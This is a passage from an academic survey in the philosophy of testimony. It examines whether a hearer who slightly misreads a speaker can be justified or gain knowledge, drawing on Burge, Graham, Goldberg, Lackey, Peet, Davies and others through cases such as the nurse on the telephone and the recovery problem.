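Goldberg's charge partly depends on inferring "lucky" from "contingent". People in Britain drive on the left because of training and the disapproval of other drivers, and they might have driven on the right. But a pedestrian there who looks right before stepping off the kerb is not lucky to be safe. Whether someone is lucky to rely on a regularity depends on how easily it could have failed on that occasion. If nearly everyone has learned to defer, and could hardly have grown up without learning to, then a hearer who assumes that a stranger defers is using a reliable method.

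A hearer runs a greater risk with rare words. Someone can think for years that "nonplussed" means unconcerned, because he seldom says it and nobody corrects him. If he is willing to accept correction, then on Pollock's account he is still talking about being bewildered, but that willingness doesn't keep him from applying the word to the wrong people.

For this reason externalism doesn't escape the charge either. Suppose a man believes that arthritis can occur in the thigh, and no one has ever corrected him. He notices a pain in his thigh and says that his arthritis has been flaring up. According to the externalist, his friend understands exactly what he said, but the man is not a reliable source on arthritis. An internalist who thinks the man has his own concept will say that he is reliable about what he means, but that his friend misunderstands him. Pollock's internalist can agree with the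 externalist if the man is disposed to defer. On every account, the friend may come to believe falsely that the man's joints hurt. The theories disagree about whether the fault lies in what the man said or in how his friend understood it, but the friend's chance of being right is the same on all of them, and it depends on whether anyone has corrected the man.

### Where deference runs out

Deference gives two people the same reference only if they defer to experts who agree. A billion is a thousand million in American usage and a million million in older British usage. A reader who took "billion" to mean whatever the experts call a billion would still have to decide which experts to follow. The parents at the nursery had the same problem with Gus, because botanists do not count peanuts as nuts and many other people do.

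The boundaries between communities are often unclear. In *Semantic Externalism, Language Variation, and Sociolinguistic Accommodation*, Lassiter (2008) cites the Indo-Aryan languages, which are spoken in a chain of villages from Assam to Afghanistan. People in neighbouring villages understand each other, although people far apart along the chain may not, so any line between two communities would separate neighbours who understand each other. Lassiter points out that biologists can work with a rough notion of a species, but argues that a theory of reference needs communities with more precise boundaries than these.

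This is a problem for externalists who say that the community fixes reference but take for granted which community that is. Lassiter responds by letting individuals' social dispositions, including whom they identify with, help determine their community's language. This moves externalism closer to Pollock's view, on which the individual's own habits pick out the relevant experts. It also means that two people who look to different groups may refer to different things without realising it.

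Experts within one group can also disagree. Two rheumatologists may hold rival theories about what causes arthritis and still apply the word to the same patients, and this disagreement does no harm. If they classify a borderline condition differently, a patient who defers to both has no settled answer about whether it is arthritis, but she can still learn from either of them about the clear cases.

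Deference to experts doesn't explain how two people could use the word "fair" to refer to the same property. Suppose a woman tells her brother that their father's will was fair. She thinks so because it left more to the child who had less money, but he thinks a fair will divides everything equally. They could not settle this by asking an expert. A lawyer could tell them whether the will was valid, but if a moral philosopher said it was fair, the brother might reasonably want to hear her argument before he changed his mind. The siblings do seem to disagree about the same question, which suggests that "fair" refers to the same property for both, but if it does, something other than deference must explain why. Until the brother knows what his sister counts as fair, he can't learn much about the will from her remark.

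Adler is more optimistic about such words. He thinks that people's ideas of love and happiness, like their ideas of gold, differ in many details but have a common reference because people defer to the same authorities. This is plausible for gold, since anyone unsure whether a ring is gold can ask a jeweller. The authorities on love are harder to identify, and few people would defer to a psychologist about whether they love their spouses.

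Adler's other example is "adult", which some people apply to older teenagers and others do not. The law sets a voting age, but it doesn't settle whether an eighteen-year-old guest counts as an adult when a host says only adults are coming to dinner. People could defer to the majority instead of to experts, but the majority may have no exact boundary either, and the host may have had her own boundary in mind.

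Deference also can't supply what a speaker leaves unsaid, such as whether the nurse's "everyone on the ward" included the porters, so it does nothing to answer Pollock's later argument about informative content.

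## Justified belief after a slight misreading

Whether a hearer who slightly misreads a speaker has a justified belief depends on what justifies testimonial beliefs, and philosophers disagree about that. A single case makes their theories easier to compare.

The man rings the hospital to ask whether he can visit his mother today, and the nurse tells him that everyone on the ward has had the flu this week. This time they have the same concept of flu. But the nurse means the twelve patients who were there on Monday, whose test results she has just read. The man takes her to mean the patients who are there now. One of the twelve has since gone home, and a new patient has arrived from a ward that also had an outbreak. As it happens, all thirteen have had the flu, so what the nurse said and what the man believes are both true. He has no reason to suspect a misunderstanding.

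### Taking understanding at face value

In "Content Preservation" (1993), Burge, who devised the arthritis example, argued that a person is entitled to accept what others present to her as true and intelligible, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Such an entitlement is a warrant that does not depend on reasons she could cite. Graham, in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, distinguishes two entitlements in Burge's view: one to treat apparent understanding as genuine, and another to believe whatever one takes someone to have presented as true.

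The man comes to believe that the nurse said something about the present patients, and so believes it about them. His belief about what she said is false, but Burge holds that a false belief can be warranted and not merely excusable. The entitlement to accept testimony covers what the man *takes* her to have said, so his mistake doesn't cancel it.

Burge, however, distinguishes comprehension from interpretation. Comprehension is the competence that lets people understand common nouns and verbs almost automatically. To understand words whose reference varies with the occasion, they also need interpretation, which draws on general intelligence and knowledge of the context. Working out whom the nurse meant by "everyone on the ward" surely takes interpretation, so the man's warrant depends partly on how well he used what he knew about the situation. He used it well, since someone who asks about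 visiting today will naturally expect to hear about the patients who are there today.

In 1993 Burge also claimed that the warrant for accepting testimony is sometimes a priori, meaning that it doesn't come from perception. He had given up this claim by 2011, but the two entitlements do not depend on it.

Graham's view has changed in a way that matters for misreadings. In *Liberal Fundamentalism and its Rivals*, Graham defended the principle that a person's belief gains some justification if she seems to understand a speaker as presenting it as true, and this causes the belief in the normal way. Even without defeaters, that may not be enough to make the belief justified on balance. Since this justification depends on how things seem to the hearer, the man has as much of it as someone who understood the nurse exactly, but so does a hearer who gets her completely wrong, as long as it seems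 to him that he understands her.

Graham has since replaced this with a reliabilist view. *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* starts from an account of biological functions on which the heart's function is to pump blood, since hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood. Graham argues that people's capacity to comprehend and filter what others say has the function of reliably producing true beliefs, and that a belief has some entitlement if this capacity produced it while working normally. He explicitly includes cases in which a speaker asserts one thing and the hearer takes her to have asserted another.

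A capacity can work normally and still make a mistake, as when a straight stick in water looks bent to someone with perfect eyesight. The man filled in the nurse's "everyone" as most callers would have done, so his capacity for comprehension was working normally and he was entitled to his belief. He would not have been entitled to it if he had been delirious and heard "nobody" as "everybody". The newer view therefore denies entitlement in some cases of bad misreading where the older view allowed it.

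Filtering is unlikely to help the man. Graham cites experiments in which children of 16 months paid more attention to a speaker who called a cup a dog, and three- and four-year-olds were less ready to believe speakers who sounded unsure or had been wrong before. Adults also check what they hear against what they already believe. These filters can stop people from accepting false statements, but hearers will often still miss a misreading, because they tend to fill in what a speaker leaves unsaid with their own beliefs, so the result fits those beliefs.

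Graham's statement of the reliabilist principle in *What's Wrong With Testimony?* makes mismatch more of a problem because it requires the hearer's system for comprehending assertions to be reliable. If a reliable system must usually deliver exactly what the speaker asserted, and exact matches are as rare as Pollock argues, then almost all hearers fail the requirement, even the few who do match the speaker exactly. It seems better to measure the system by how often hearers end up with true beliefs when speakers are right. This measure fits the function Graham gives the system, and it counts slight misreadings against the system only when they lead to false beliefs.

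### Reasons and probabilities

Reductionists hold that the hearer needs evidence. On the simplest reductionist view, which Schmitt describes in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, the hearer infers his belief from the speaker's testimony. Like the twin who misunderstood the nurse, the man can make this inference despite his mistake about what the speaker said. How much the inference supports his belief depends on how likely a misreading is and how much harm one would do.

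**Illustration, with invented figures.** Let p be what the nurse said about Monday's patients, and q what the man believes about today's.

- p is true with probability 0.95.
- q is true in 0.9 of the cases where p is true, because the new patient has probably had the flu as well.
- q is true in 0.1 of the cases where p is false, because the only patient who escaped the flu may be the one who went home.

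P(q) = (0.95 × 0.9) + (0.05 × 0.1) = 0.855 + 0.005 = 0.86

So the misreading lowers the probability of the man's belief to 0.86, from the 0.95 it would have had if he had understood her exactly. Whether 0.86 is enough depends on how probable a belief must be to be justified, and philosophers who accept a threshold disagree about where it lies.

But 0.86 is the right figure only for someone who knows which patients the nurse meant. The man doesn't, so he should allow for both possibilities. Suppose that, given what he knows, there is an 80% chance he has understood her exactly and a 20% chance he has misread her in roughly this way. The probability that his belief is true is then (0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.86), or about 0.93. If he thought a misreading as likely as not, it would still be about 0.9. Most reductionists judge a hearer by the reasons he has, so they should use one of these higher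 figures.

Speakers and hearers in the experiments overestimated how well they understood each other. A hearer who reads about this has a reason to be less sure that he knows exactly what others mean. But the calculation helps show that he needn't be much less sure of what he has learned from them, as long as his misreadings usually leave him with true beliefs.

Reductionists have to explain how an ordinary hearer could know that. Critics already object that few people have checked enough testimony to show that speakers are reliable. Evidence about one's own misreadings must be even harder to collect, since people seldom discover them. The man might reply that for years he has acted on what nurses, shop assistants and bus drivers told him, and things have usually turned out as he expected. This is evidence that he tends to form true beliefs after listening to people, whether or not he understood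 them exactly, and it may be all he needs.

### Theories that look to the speaker

Goldberg's *Relying on Others* (2010) extends reliabilism to the speaker. In his example, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred, whom Wilma knows to be reliable, tells her that Barney has been at a conference all day. In one case Fred knows this, and in the other he makes it up and happens to be right. As with the two hearers in *Anti-Individualism*, only the speaker differs, but Wilma's belief seems better in the first case. Goldberg concludes that the process behind her belief includes whatever led Fred to make his statement, and that her justification depends on the reliability of that whole process.

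The process behind the man's belief begins with the test results and ends with a belief about a slightly different group of patients. In the illustration, it produces a true belief 86% of the time. A reliabilist who considers this rate high enough can call his belief justified, because justification depends on how often the final beliefs are true, not on whether the content stays the same along the way. Goldberg would probably still exclude the man, but he would need his separate argument about epistemic reliance to do so.

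Reliabilists also have to decide how to describe the process that produced the hearer's belief. Believing what nurses say about their patients is very reliable, but taking remarks about Monday's patients to be about today's is reliable only on wards where few patients come and go.

The encyclopedia attributes another objection to Barnett. Rebecca tells a hearer that the traffic is bad on one motorway, and Umar says that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but the hearer has no reason to trust one over the other. If the hearer's justification depends on the speaker's reliability, she is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar, which seems odd. The same oddity arises for the twin brothers if only the one who understood the nurse has a justified belief.

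Transmission views make the hearer's justification depend more on the speaker's. According to the inheritance view, which the encyclopedia attributes to Burge among others, the same evidence justifies both the speaker's belief and the hearer's. The nurse has test results for eleven of the patients the man is thinking of, but not for the new arrival. At best, he inherits good evidence for most of what he believes. He could easily inherit less. In an example from David Owens, a person proves a theorem and tells someone else that it is true, and the hearer's belief then rests on the proof. If the hearer mistook the theorem for a similar one, the proof might not support his belief.

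Lackey has argued that hearers can be justified even when speakers are not. Suppose the optometrist's patient ignores the warning about her eyes and tells a friend, who doesn't know about the warning, that she has seen a puppy. He seems justified in believing her, although she isn't justified in believing it. He can't have inherited a justification that she lacked. If Lackey is right, the man may be justified in a belief about the new patient even though the nurse isn't.

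Jäger and Shackel (2025), in *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, reach a similar conclusion about knowledge without relying on disputed examples. They consider two traditional claims: that when a speaker who knows something tells it to a hearer with no defeaters, this puts the hearer in a position to know it, and that testimony can do this only if someone in the chain of speakers knows it. They point out that a hearer usually has some opinion already, and should update it by Bayes' theorem. If h is the hypothesis and e is the fact that the speaker has testified to it, then

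P(h | e) = 1 / (1 + bx),

where b is P(not h) / P(h), which measures how doubtful the hearer was beforehand, and x is P(e | not h) / P(e | h), which is small if the speaker would be much less likely to say this if it were false.

Suppose, with invented figures, that knowledge requires a probability of at least 0.9. A hearer who gave h a probability of only 0.1 has b = 9. If she thinks the speaker is 20 times as likely to assert h when it is true as when it is false, x = 0.05, and her new probability is about 0.69. She isn't in a position to know h, even if the speaker knows it. Another hearer gave h a probability of 0.8, so b = 0.25. She hears h from a hesitant speaker who is only five times as likely to say it when it is true as when it is false, so x = 0.2. Her probability rises to about 0.95, although the speaker may not be confident enough to know h himself. Jäger and Shackel conclude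 that a speaker's knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for putting a hearer in a position to know.

Their model assumes that the speaker and the hearer have the same hypothesis in mind. If they don't, the hearer updates on testimony the speaker never gave. The man treats the nurse as having testified about today's patients, and so becomes more confident than her actual words warrant. But their argument does remove one reason for dismissing his belief, which is that the nurse doesn't know whether everyone now on the ward has had the flu. If a hearer can know something that nobody in the chain knows, her not knowing this is not decisive.

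### Giving one's word

Assurance theorists, including Richard Moran, Edward Hinchman and Paul Faulkner, think that the theories so far leave out what is special about telling. On their view, a speaker who tells a hearer something guarantees that it is true, as well as giving him evidence, and the guarantee gives him a reason to believe it. They don't count this reason as evidence, because a guarantee has to be given intentionally, while a fingerprint is evidence whatever anyone intends.

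A guarantee covers only what the speaker guarantees, so the man has none for his belief about today's patients. His position is even worse under Hinchman's definition of telling, which says that a speaker tells a hearer that p only if he recognises that, in asserting that p, she intends to give him a reason to believe it. The man doesn't recognise that the nurse is asserting anything about Monday's patients. Taken strictly, the definition therefore implies that she has told him nothing about which patients, Monday's or today's, have had the flu.

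An assurance theorist can allow that the nurse's words are evidence for the man's belief. Moran thinks that when hearers learn something from a speaker that she didn't mean to express, "they are on their own" in judging its significance. Lackey's eavesdropper example suggests that such hearers may not lose much. Evelyn overhears a man telling his friend that the ice cream shop is open. The assurance is meant only for the friend, but if the friend and Evelyn know the same things about the speaker, her belief seems no less justified than his.

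In *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, Goldberg (2010) gives another reason to think testimony can work without a guarantee. In his example, a speaker with very high standards asserts only what meets them, and even her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who knows her record believes one of her speculations because she made it. She hasn't vouched for it, but Goldberg counts this as testimony because the hearer relies on her authority and on how she has represented things. So even where Goldberg doesn't require a guarantee, he still ties the hearer's belief to the content of what the speaker said.

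#### Peet on deniability

Assurance theories face a difficulty even when the hearer has understood the speaker perfectly. In *Testimony, Pragmatics, and Plausible Deniability*, Peet (2015) imagines a host who hides some craft lagers outside to keep them for himself. He tells Sally, a new student, that every beer is in the fridge. When someone finds the lagers and challenges him, he says he had heard that Sally was a vegan and meant every beer a vegan could drink. He is lying about what he meant, but his explanation is plausible.

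In Peet's terms, the host has plausible deniability about what Sally took him to mean. He can tell a story, with at least some believability, on which a reasonable person might have said the same words without meaning that. Peet uses this idea to argue as follows:

1. Hearers often have to rely heavily on their view of the context to work out what a speaker has asserted.
2. When they do, the speaker can often plausibly deny that she meant what they took her to mean.
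3. A speaker who can deny this can disclaim responsibility for the hearer's belief, so she has not publicly taken responsibility for it.
4. If testimony justifies a belief only because the speaker has publicly taken responsibility for it, then hearers often lack this justification.

Elizabeth Fricker had made a similar point about what speakers hint at. She thought speakers could not escape responsibility for what they state outright, but Peet's beer example is meant to show that they sometimes can.

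One might reply that Sally should believe only that the host meant one of several things, and therefore that at least one of them is true. He couldn't plausibly deny that he meant at least one of them. Peet answers that people don't limit their beliefs in this way. Sally would be surprised to find the lagers outside, so she must have believed something more definite. And an imaginative speaker can always think of a reading that the hearer hasn't considered, which would leave her with little more than the belief that there is some beer in the fridge.

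Peet expects the problem to be worst in religious discourse, public politics and everyday ethical discussion. Elsewhere, a speaker who keeps claiming to have been misunderstood will soon lose credibility, although she may get away with it once.

#### Davies on responsibility

Davies (2017) replies in *Testimony, recovery and plausible deniability* that being able to deny a commitment doesn't mean one never made it. People sometimes commit themselves in words they could later pass off as a joke. If they later claim they were joking, they are lying about what they did. Moran's guarantee gives the hearer a right to complain if what he was told is false, and the speaker can give him that right even if she could later deny having given it.

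The mere possibility of a denial also doesn't prevent hearers from knowing what a speaker meant. If it did, people would know very little. Someone who sees Mary in the supermarket, for example, knows that she is in town, even though a third person could mislead him by insisting that she was in Mexico.

Davies thinks that Peet's argument is a more serious threat to Fricker's theory, which says that hearers can trust speakers because speakers want to avoid blame for saying something false. But he argues that a plausible denial needn't remove the blame. Suppose someone giving directions to his car says that it is red, meaning its undercoat, although its surface is blue. The listener reasonably looks for a car with a red surface. Even if she accepts that he meant the undercoat, she can blame him for misleading her.

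According to Davies, Peet overlooks this because he treats interpretation as the hearer's job, when speakers also work to make their meaning clear. In one of his examples, two barmen have been bringing beer in from the yard after a wedding party. One asks whether they have finished, and the other says that every beer is in the fridge. He must mean the beers from the yard, or he wouldn't be answering the question. In a heatwave, when they need to save all their stock, "every beer" would also include the beers upstairs. If the speaker hasn't made clear what task he has in mind, a misunderstanding may be his fault.

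Davies's reply to Peet is convincing for hearers like Sally, who understood what the speaker meant, but it helps less with the man on the telephone. He asked about visiting today, so the nurse should have realised that he would think she meant today's patients. Davies would hold her responsible for his having this belief, but says explicitly that a speaker in her position has no obligation to defend its truth. An assurance theorist therefore still can't find a guarantee for it. On a theory like Fricker's, the man's belief has more support, because nurses who expect blame for misleading callers have a reason to avoid remarks that callers are likely to misread. Peet sees some truth in a similar idea, but he thinks people take much less care over what others will predictably infer from their words than over what they openly say.

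Peet (2024), in *The Puzzle of Plausible Deniability*, gives a later account that is easier to combine with the evidence-based theories. He proposes that a speaker keeps plausible deniability by making her meaning obvious without putting the hearer in a position to know it. The hearer is like someone with one ticket in a large lottery, who can justifiably be almost certain that it will lose but who, according to many philosophers, does not know that it will. If this is right, a hearer can have excellent evidence of what a speaker meant, and be justified in believing her, even when she could plausibly deny having meant it.

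### How much closeness matters

The theories diverge further if the new patient has come from a ward with no flu. The man's belief is then true in only 20% of the cases where the nurse's statement is true and 2% of the cases where it is false, so its probability falls from 86% to about 19%. The man knows nothing about the new patient, so the conversation and his reasons for believing the nurse are the same as before.

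| Source of justification | New patient from a ward with flu | New patient from a ward without flu | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeming to understand an assertion | Some justification | Some justification | Wild misreadings gain some too |
| A capacity for comprehension that works normally | Some justification | Some justification, if such misreadings usually do no harm | Needs an account of which misreadings are normal |
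| The hearer's own evidence | Justified, if he has reason to trust the nurse and his reading of her | The same | Requires evidence about his own understanding |
| A reliable process that includes the speaker | Justified, if 0.86 is high enough | Not justified, if the process is described narrowly | Equally careful hearers can differ in justification |
| Evidence inherited from the speaker | Only for part of what he believes | Only for part of what he believes | Mismatch often leaves hearers without full justification |
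| The speaker's assurance | None from the assurance | None from the assurance | Hearers often lack the reason that telling is supposed to give |

The man's belief is easiest to count as justified on theories where justification depends on his evidence or on how his capacities work. On these theories, the similarity between his content and the nurse's does not justify his belief, since he would be just as reasonable if the difference were larger, provided he could not detect it. Similarity matters more directly to a reliabilist who counts the speaker as part of the process that produces the belief, but only because when one of two similar contents is true, the other tends to be true as well.

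This drawback seems acceptable. People call a belief justified partly to say that its holder did nothing wrong in forming it, and the man did nothing wrong. If mismatches are as common as Pollock thinks, a theory that denied that the man's belief is justified would have to treat much of what people learn from conversation as unjustified. Assurance theorists can avoid that result by accepting that evidence justifies his belief and using the guarantee to explain what he may demand from the nurse instead. If the new patient turns out not to have had the flu, the man can reasonably expect the nurse to apologise for being unclear, but not to defend what he believed.

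## Luck, safety and knowledge from a near match

The man on the telephone can be justified in believing that everyone now on the ward has had the flu, even though the nurse was talking about Monday's patients. He may still not know it, because a belief that is right only by luck isn't knowledge. A mismatch is an obvious source of luck, but hearers can also be lucky without one.

### Matching by accident

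Peet (2019), in *Knowledge-Yielding Communication*, discusses an example from Brian Loar (1976). Smith and Jones have been talking about a man they see on the train every morning. They don't realise that he is also the man on the television in front of them. Smith says, "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on the television, but Jones thinks Smith means the man on the train.

If contents differ only when they represent different things, Jones believes exactly what Smith asserted, since both believe the same man is a stockbroker. But Jones doesn't seem to have learned this from Smith. If someone else had been on television, Jones would still have formed his belief about the man on the train, even though Smith's remark would have been about someone else.

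Loar concluded that the content of "he" must include more than the man it refers to. In 1995, Heck concluded from such cases that the hearer must *know* the truth conditions of what the speaker said. Jones gets these right, but only by accident. Heck's requirement allows two people to think of the man in slightly different ways, as long as the hearer knows which man the speaker is talking about.

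On a finer-grained view of content, Smith and Jones have different contents because one thinks of the man as the person on television and the other as the person on the train. But Alex Byrne and Michael Thau showed in 1996 that even the descriptions can match by chance. In their example, a patient with amnesia is in room 101 of a hospital. Tony privately names him Winston and thinks of him as the amnesiac in room 101. Alex doesn't know that Tony has seen the patient, but happens to choose the same name and think of him under the same description. Alex says, "Winston will never recover", and Tony believes it. Tony doesn't gain knowledge from what Alex said, even though they use the same name and description for the same patient.

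One could object that Tony had no right to assume that Alex was using the name in the same way. Peet answers that the case can include a good reason for this assumption, as long as the assumption is true only by luck. He also notes that some Fregeans have a better reply, because they distinguish ways of thinking by what makes a thought about a particular person, not by the description that goes with it. Tony and Alex each came to think about the patient independently, so on this view they think of him in different ways.

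These cases do not refute the same-content condition, because it is only a necessary condition. Goldberg also requires the hearer to have a reliable way of working out what the speaker said, and neither Jones nor Tony has one. But if the hearer needs protection from luck even when the contents are identical, that protection may be what matters, and a hearer might be able to have it without identical contents.

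### The recovery problem

Peet (2016), in *Testimony and the Epistemic Uncertainty of Interpretation*, argues that in everyday conversation hearers often lack this protection. Sally is at Matt's house. She says she is hungry and asks whether there is any food. Matt replies, "Sorry, there isn't any food, let's order a pizza." He obviously doesn't mean that there is no food anywhere in the world, but he could mean any of these:

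1. Matt has no food of his own.
2. Neither Matt nor his housemate, Tom, has any food.
3. There is nothing to eat that Matt would be happy to share.
4. Of the kinds of food just mentioned, there is none that Sally likes.

Peet calls these epistemic candidates, meaning propositions that, for all Sally can tell, Matt could have asserted. Which of them he asserted depends on fine details of the situation, probably including his exact intentions, which she can't observe. She also interprets him instantly, without going through the options. The recovery problem is that she will probably settle on something like one of the four, but it will be the right one only by luck.

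The problem would be harmless if Matt spoke only when he knew every candidate to be true, but he is answering a casual question about supper. Suppose he means only that he has no food of his own. Sally knows that Tom is happy for anyone to eat his food, so she takes Matt to mean the second candidate. If Tom has a lasagne in the fridge, her belief is false.

According to Peet, a problem remains if the house contains no food at all. Sally's belief is then true, but Tom usually keeps food in the house and could easily have had some that day. If he had, Matt would still have given the same answer, because he wasn't thinking about Tom, and Sally would still have believed it, so her belief is unsafe. It also fails another common test for knowledge, sensitivity, which requires that she would not have held the belief if it had been false.

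Peet compares Sally to someone drawing propositions out of a hat. Her ability to understand people keeps obviously false propositions out of the hat, but it can't remove the second candidate on days when Tom has food. Peet expects the problem to be most common in relaxed conversation, at home or in the pub. When a mistake would have serious consequences, speakers choose their words more carefully, and hearers are slower to believe them.

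Peet rejects the objection that Sally should have been more cautious because the risk of misunderstanding Matt was a defeater for her belief. He replies that ordinary hearers can't be expected to know about a problem that specialists in testimony had overlooked. They won't learn about it from experience either, since a slight misunderstanding usually does no visible harm. Requiring Sally to know exactly what Matt asserted would be a worse response, because she would then have no right to her belief even if Matt had known all four candidates to be true.

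A more promising reply is that Sally believes only something vague, which is true on every reading. Peet objects that people have many beliefs they never put into words, such as that there are no plastic mice on Mars, and that these beliefs show in their behaviour. Sally would be surprised to find her favourite food in the fridge with Tom's name on it. Her surprise might show only that she thought this unlikely, but if Tom's partner came in and asked whether anyone knew if there was any food, Sally would naturally say that there wasn't. People don't usually assert things they merely consider likely.

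The hearer may also hold a vaguer belief, which may be safe. Peet doesn't find this very reassuring, because the hearer will act on the more specific belief. Someone who would have mistaken a beer bottle for a water bottle may still know that there is a bottle in front of him, but that knowledge won't help him if he is about to drive.

#### Davies on what every reading implies

Davies, in *Testimonial Knowledge and Context-Sensitivity*, objects that a belief's safety depends on the method that produced it, and that Sally has a good method available. She can limit her beliefs to what she has reason to think Matt's statement implies, even if she doesn't know exactly what he stated. Davies calls this the e-method. It produces safe beliefs if the speaker is reliable and the hearer's reasons aren't misleading.

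Davies thinks people do use this method. If you found a recording of someone saying "There isn't any food" and knew nothing else about it, you would conclude very little. If you saw a woman say it sadly to a begging dog, you would conclude that she had nothing suitable for the dog. If one homeless woman said it to another while they searched a dumpster, you would conclude something else. People tend to believe about as much as their evidence about the speaker's meaning supports.

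He then returns to Matt's reply. Sally was about to ask for something to eat, and Matt's apology and suggestion of pizza make sense only as a response to that. If they had been listing the contents of a shipwreck, the same reply would have sounded like a joke. So whatever Matt asserted, it implies there is nothing in the house for Sally to eat. Since she knows Tom shares his food, she has reason to think this includes Tom's food.

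Davies expects the same thing to happen with any similar example. An example in which a hearer forms a certain belief is believable only if she has a reason to think the speaker's statement implies it, but that reason can be good without being conclusive. The man on the telephone has good reason to think the nurse means today's patients, but she doesn't. Hearers will often have to believe very little if they may believe only what follows from every reading they can't rule out. Allowing them to ignore unlikely readings means they will sometimes be wrong, or right only by luck.

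Davies would say that the nurse gave the man misleading evidence. He accepts that speakers do this, but denies that they are especially likely to whenever the hearer can't identify their exact content. People learn to speak clearly without thinking about every possible misunderstanding, just as an experienced birdwatcher identifies birds without thinking about every feature.

He thinks misplaced certainty is the greater danger. In one of his examples, a mother asks whether John is ready, meaning ready for a boarding school entrance exam, and the father says yes. They are hiding their plans from John's sister, who is waiting for him to come down for soccer practice and naturally thinks they are talking about that. Social anxiety can similarly lead someone to hear an innocent remark as an insult.

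Peet and Davies therefore disagree partly about how often speakers suggest things they have no grounds for. Keysar and Henly found that speakers overestimate how well they are understood, which gives Peet some support, but the study used deliberately ambiguous sentences. Davies is surely right that a belief is not unsafe merely because the hearer does not know the speaker's exact content.

In *The Recovery Problem's Threat to Consent Testimony*, Suda (2023) argues that Davies's method works for ordinary statements but not for statements of consent, such as "I agree to lend you my car." Consent also permits the hearer to do something, so he needs to know exactly what it covers. If a patient agrees to cancer treatment only on condition that it preserves her fertility, a doctor who misses that condition could seriously wrong her. Suda concludes that hearers may have to settle for more limited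 knowledge in such cases, though it can still be useful. A friend who borrows the car may not know whether he is allowed to take it on rough tracks, but he can know that he is allowed to drive it carefully to the shops.

### When a mismatch is harmless

In *Anti-Individualism*, Goldberg argues that an unreliable grasp of what a speaker says always prevents knowledge. If the speaker could easily have said something else, the hearer could easily have believed p when the speaker hadn't said it. If p is contingent, meaning it could have been false, p will be false in some of these possibilities.

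Peet replies that something can be contingent without being *easily* false. It is contingent that there are mountains in Switzerland, but no small change in today's events would have removed them. What the speaker meant and what the hearer understood might also have the same truth conditions, or differ in truth value only in circumstances very unlike the actual ones. Or the speaker might know that the hearer's reading is true and let the misunderstanding pass.

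Peet later gives an example of this last possibility. Branden tells Emily that Michael Jordan is tall. Branden uses "tall" to mean over 1.8 metres, while Emily's cut-off is a tiny fraction of a millimetre lower. Jordan is 1.98 metres tall, so neither of them could easily have been wrong. Emily seems to know that he is tall by her standard, even though Branden asserted something slightly different.

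Nobody has such a precise cut-off, but Peet points out that the case works just as well if Branden and Emily both use "tall" vaguely, provided that the vagueness covers slightly different heights. An externalist might reply that the community gives both the same standard. Peet answers that they could come from communities whose usage differs slightly but whose members have no trouble talking to each other.

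Emily has the lower cut-off, so her content follows from Branden's. But Peet notes that the verdict is the same if they swap cut-offs, as long as Branden would avoid calling people tall when they only just meet his. Emily's content would then be slightly stronger than Branden's, but her belief would still be safe because Jordan's height is far from both cut-offs.

Likewise, if a household buys milk every morning and never keeps it overnight, whether the speaker's limit is three days or ten makes no difference to the safety of the hearer's belief about the milk in the fridge. Safety depends on whether the facts could easily have made one content true and the other false.

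### Peet's account

Peet wants a theory that allows for slight mismatches but excludes lucky matches. He asks how what a speaker means must relate to what a hearer takes her to mean if the hearer is to gain knowledge. He sets aside failures that have other causes. If Mary lies to Petra that Tom is out of town, and Petra understands her, they have communicated well enough, though Petra doesn't gain knowledge. If Mary says that Tom is in town and Petra hears that Tom is a *clown*, communication has failed, and Petra doesn't know that Tom is a clown even if he is one.

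Peet uses an example about beer to show that requiring the two contents to be similar would not be enough. Sam and Marie have bought beer for a party, and some guests have brought their own to share. Sam arrives late and asks Marie and Molly, one of the guests, whether there is any beer left. He means any beer he could drink, but Marie thinks he means the beer the two of them bought. She says there isn't any left, and Sam comes to believe that all the beer at the party has gone.

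In fact, none of the guests' beer is left. Molly knows this, and realises that Sam and Marie may have misunderstood each other. She would have corrected Marie if the guests had any beer left, but she says nothing because Sam will be right whether or not there was a misunderstanding. Peet thinks that Sam gains knowledge because of Molly. Without her, he could easily have been wrong, since Marie would have given the same answer even if the guests had beer left. What Marie meant and what Sam understood are equally similar whether or not Molly is there, so their similarity can't settle whether Sam gains knowledge.

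Peet grants that knowledge may still require some similarity between the contents. But he thinks it is uninformative to say so without explaining how similar they must be, and in what respects. He therefore starts from knowledge itself, which he takes to be, roughly, true belief that is neither lucky nor deviant, meaning that the belief must also be justified and become true or safe in the right sort of way. Communication can prevent knowledge only by making the hearer's belief false, lucky or deviant. Peet argues that it can make the belief false only if the speaker's and hearer's contents have different truth values. He arrives at an account with five conditions:

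1. The speaker is trying to communicate some content, and the hearer takes her to be communicating some content.
2. The two contents have the same truth value, either both true or both false.
3. They could not easily have had different truth values.
4. It is not a mere coincidence that they have the same truth value.
5. The match comes about in the right sort of way.

A hearer can meet these conditions and still not gain knowledge, for example because the speaker is dishonest or the hearer has no right to trust her. Peet offers the conditions only as an account of what communication must contribute.

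#### Easily having differed

The third condition also covers sentences other than the one the speaker actually uses. Suppose a broken calculator displays random numbers and happens to give 10,813 when Ben enters 1,867 + 8,946. That is correct, and the sum could not have been different. But Ben doesn't know the answer, because the same calculator would have given him wrong answers to similar questions.

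Peet treats misunderstandings in the same way. Sue tells Pete that Germany invaded France in the Second World War. Pete confuses France with Poland and comes to believe that Germany invaded Poland. Both claims are true, and would still have been true if small details of the day had been different. But if Sue had said that the Allies liberated France in 1944, Pete would have believed the same of Poland, which is false. He was lucky to form a true belief, because the same confusion could easily have given him a false one from another sentence.

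This explains why the speaker's and hearer's contents usually have to be similar, although Peet doesn't list similarity as a condition. If two people understand a word very differently, one of them could normally have used it to say many things that would have misled the other.

#### Coincidence

Some lucky matches could not easily have failed. In a second version of the stockbroker case, Jones realises that Smith has the man on the television in mind, and notices that this man looks very much like the man on the train. Jones assumes that Smith has noticed too and is now talking about the man on the train. If Jones had missed the resemblance, he would have taken Smith to mean the man on the television. Either way, he would have thought of the right man, because the man on the television is the man on the train.

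Peet compares this to an example of Lackey's. Sophie buries treasure at the only spot in the north-west corner of her island where roses will grow. A month later, Vincent goes there to plant a rose bush in memory of his mother, who loved roses and that corner of the island, and he digs up the treasure. He would have found it even if many details had been different, but it still seems lucky that he did, because his choice of place had nothing to do with hers.

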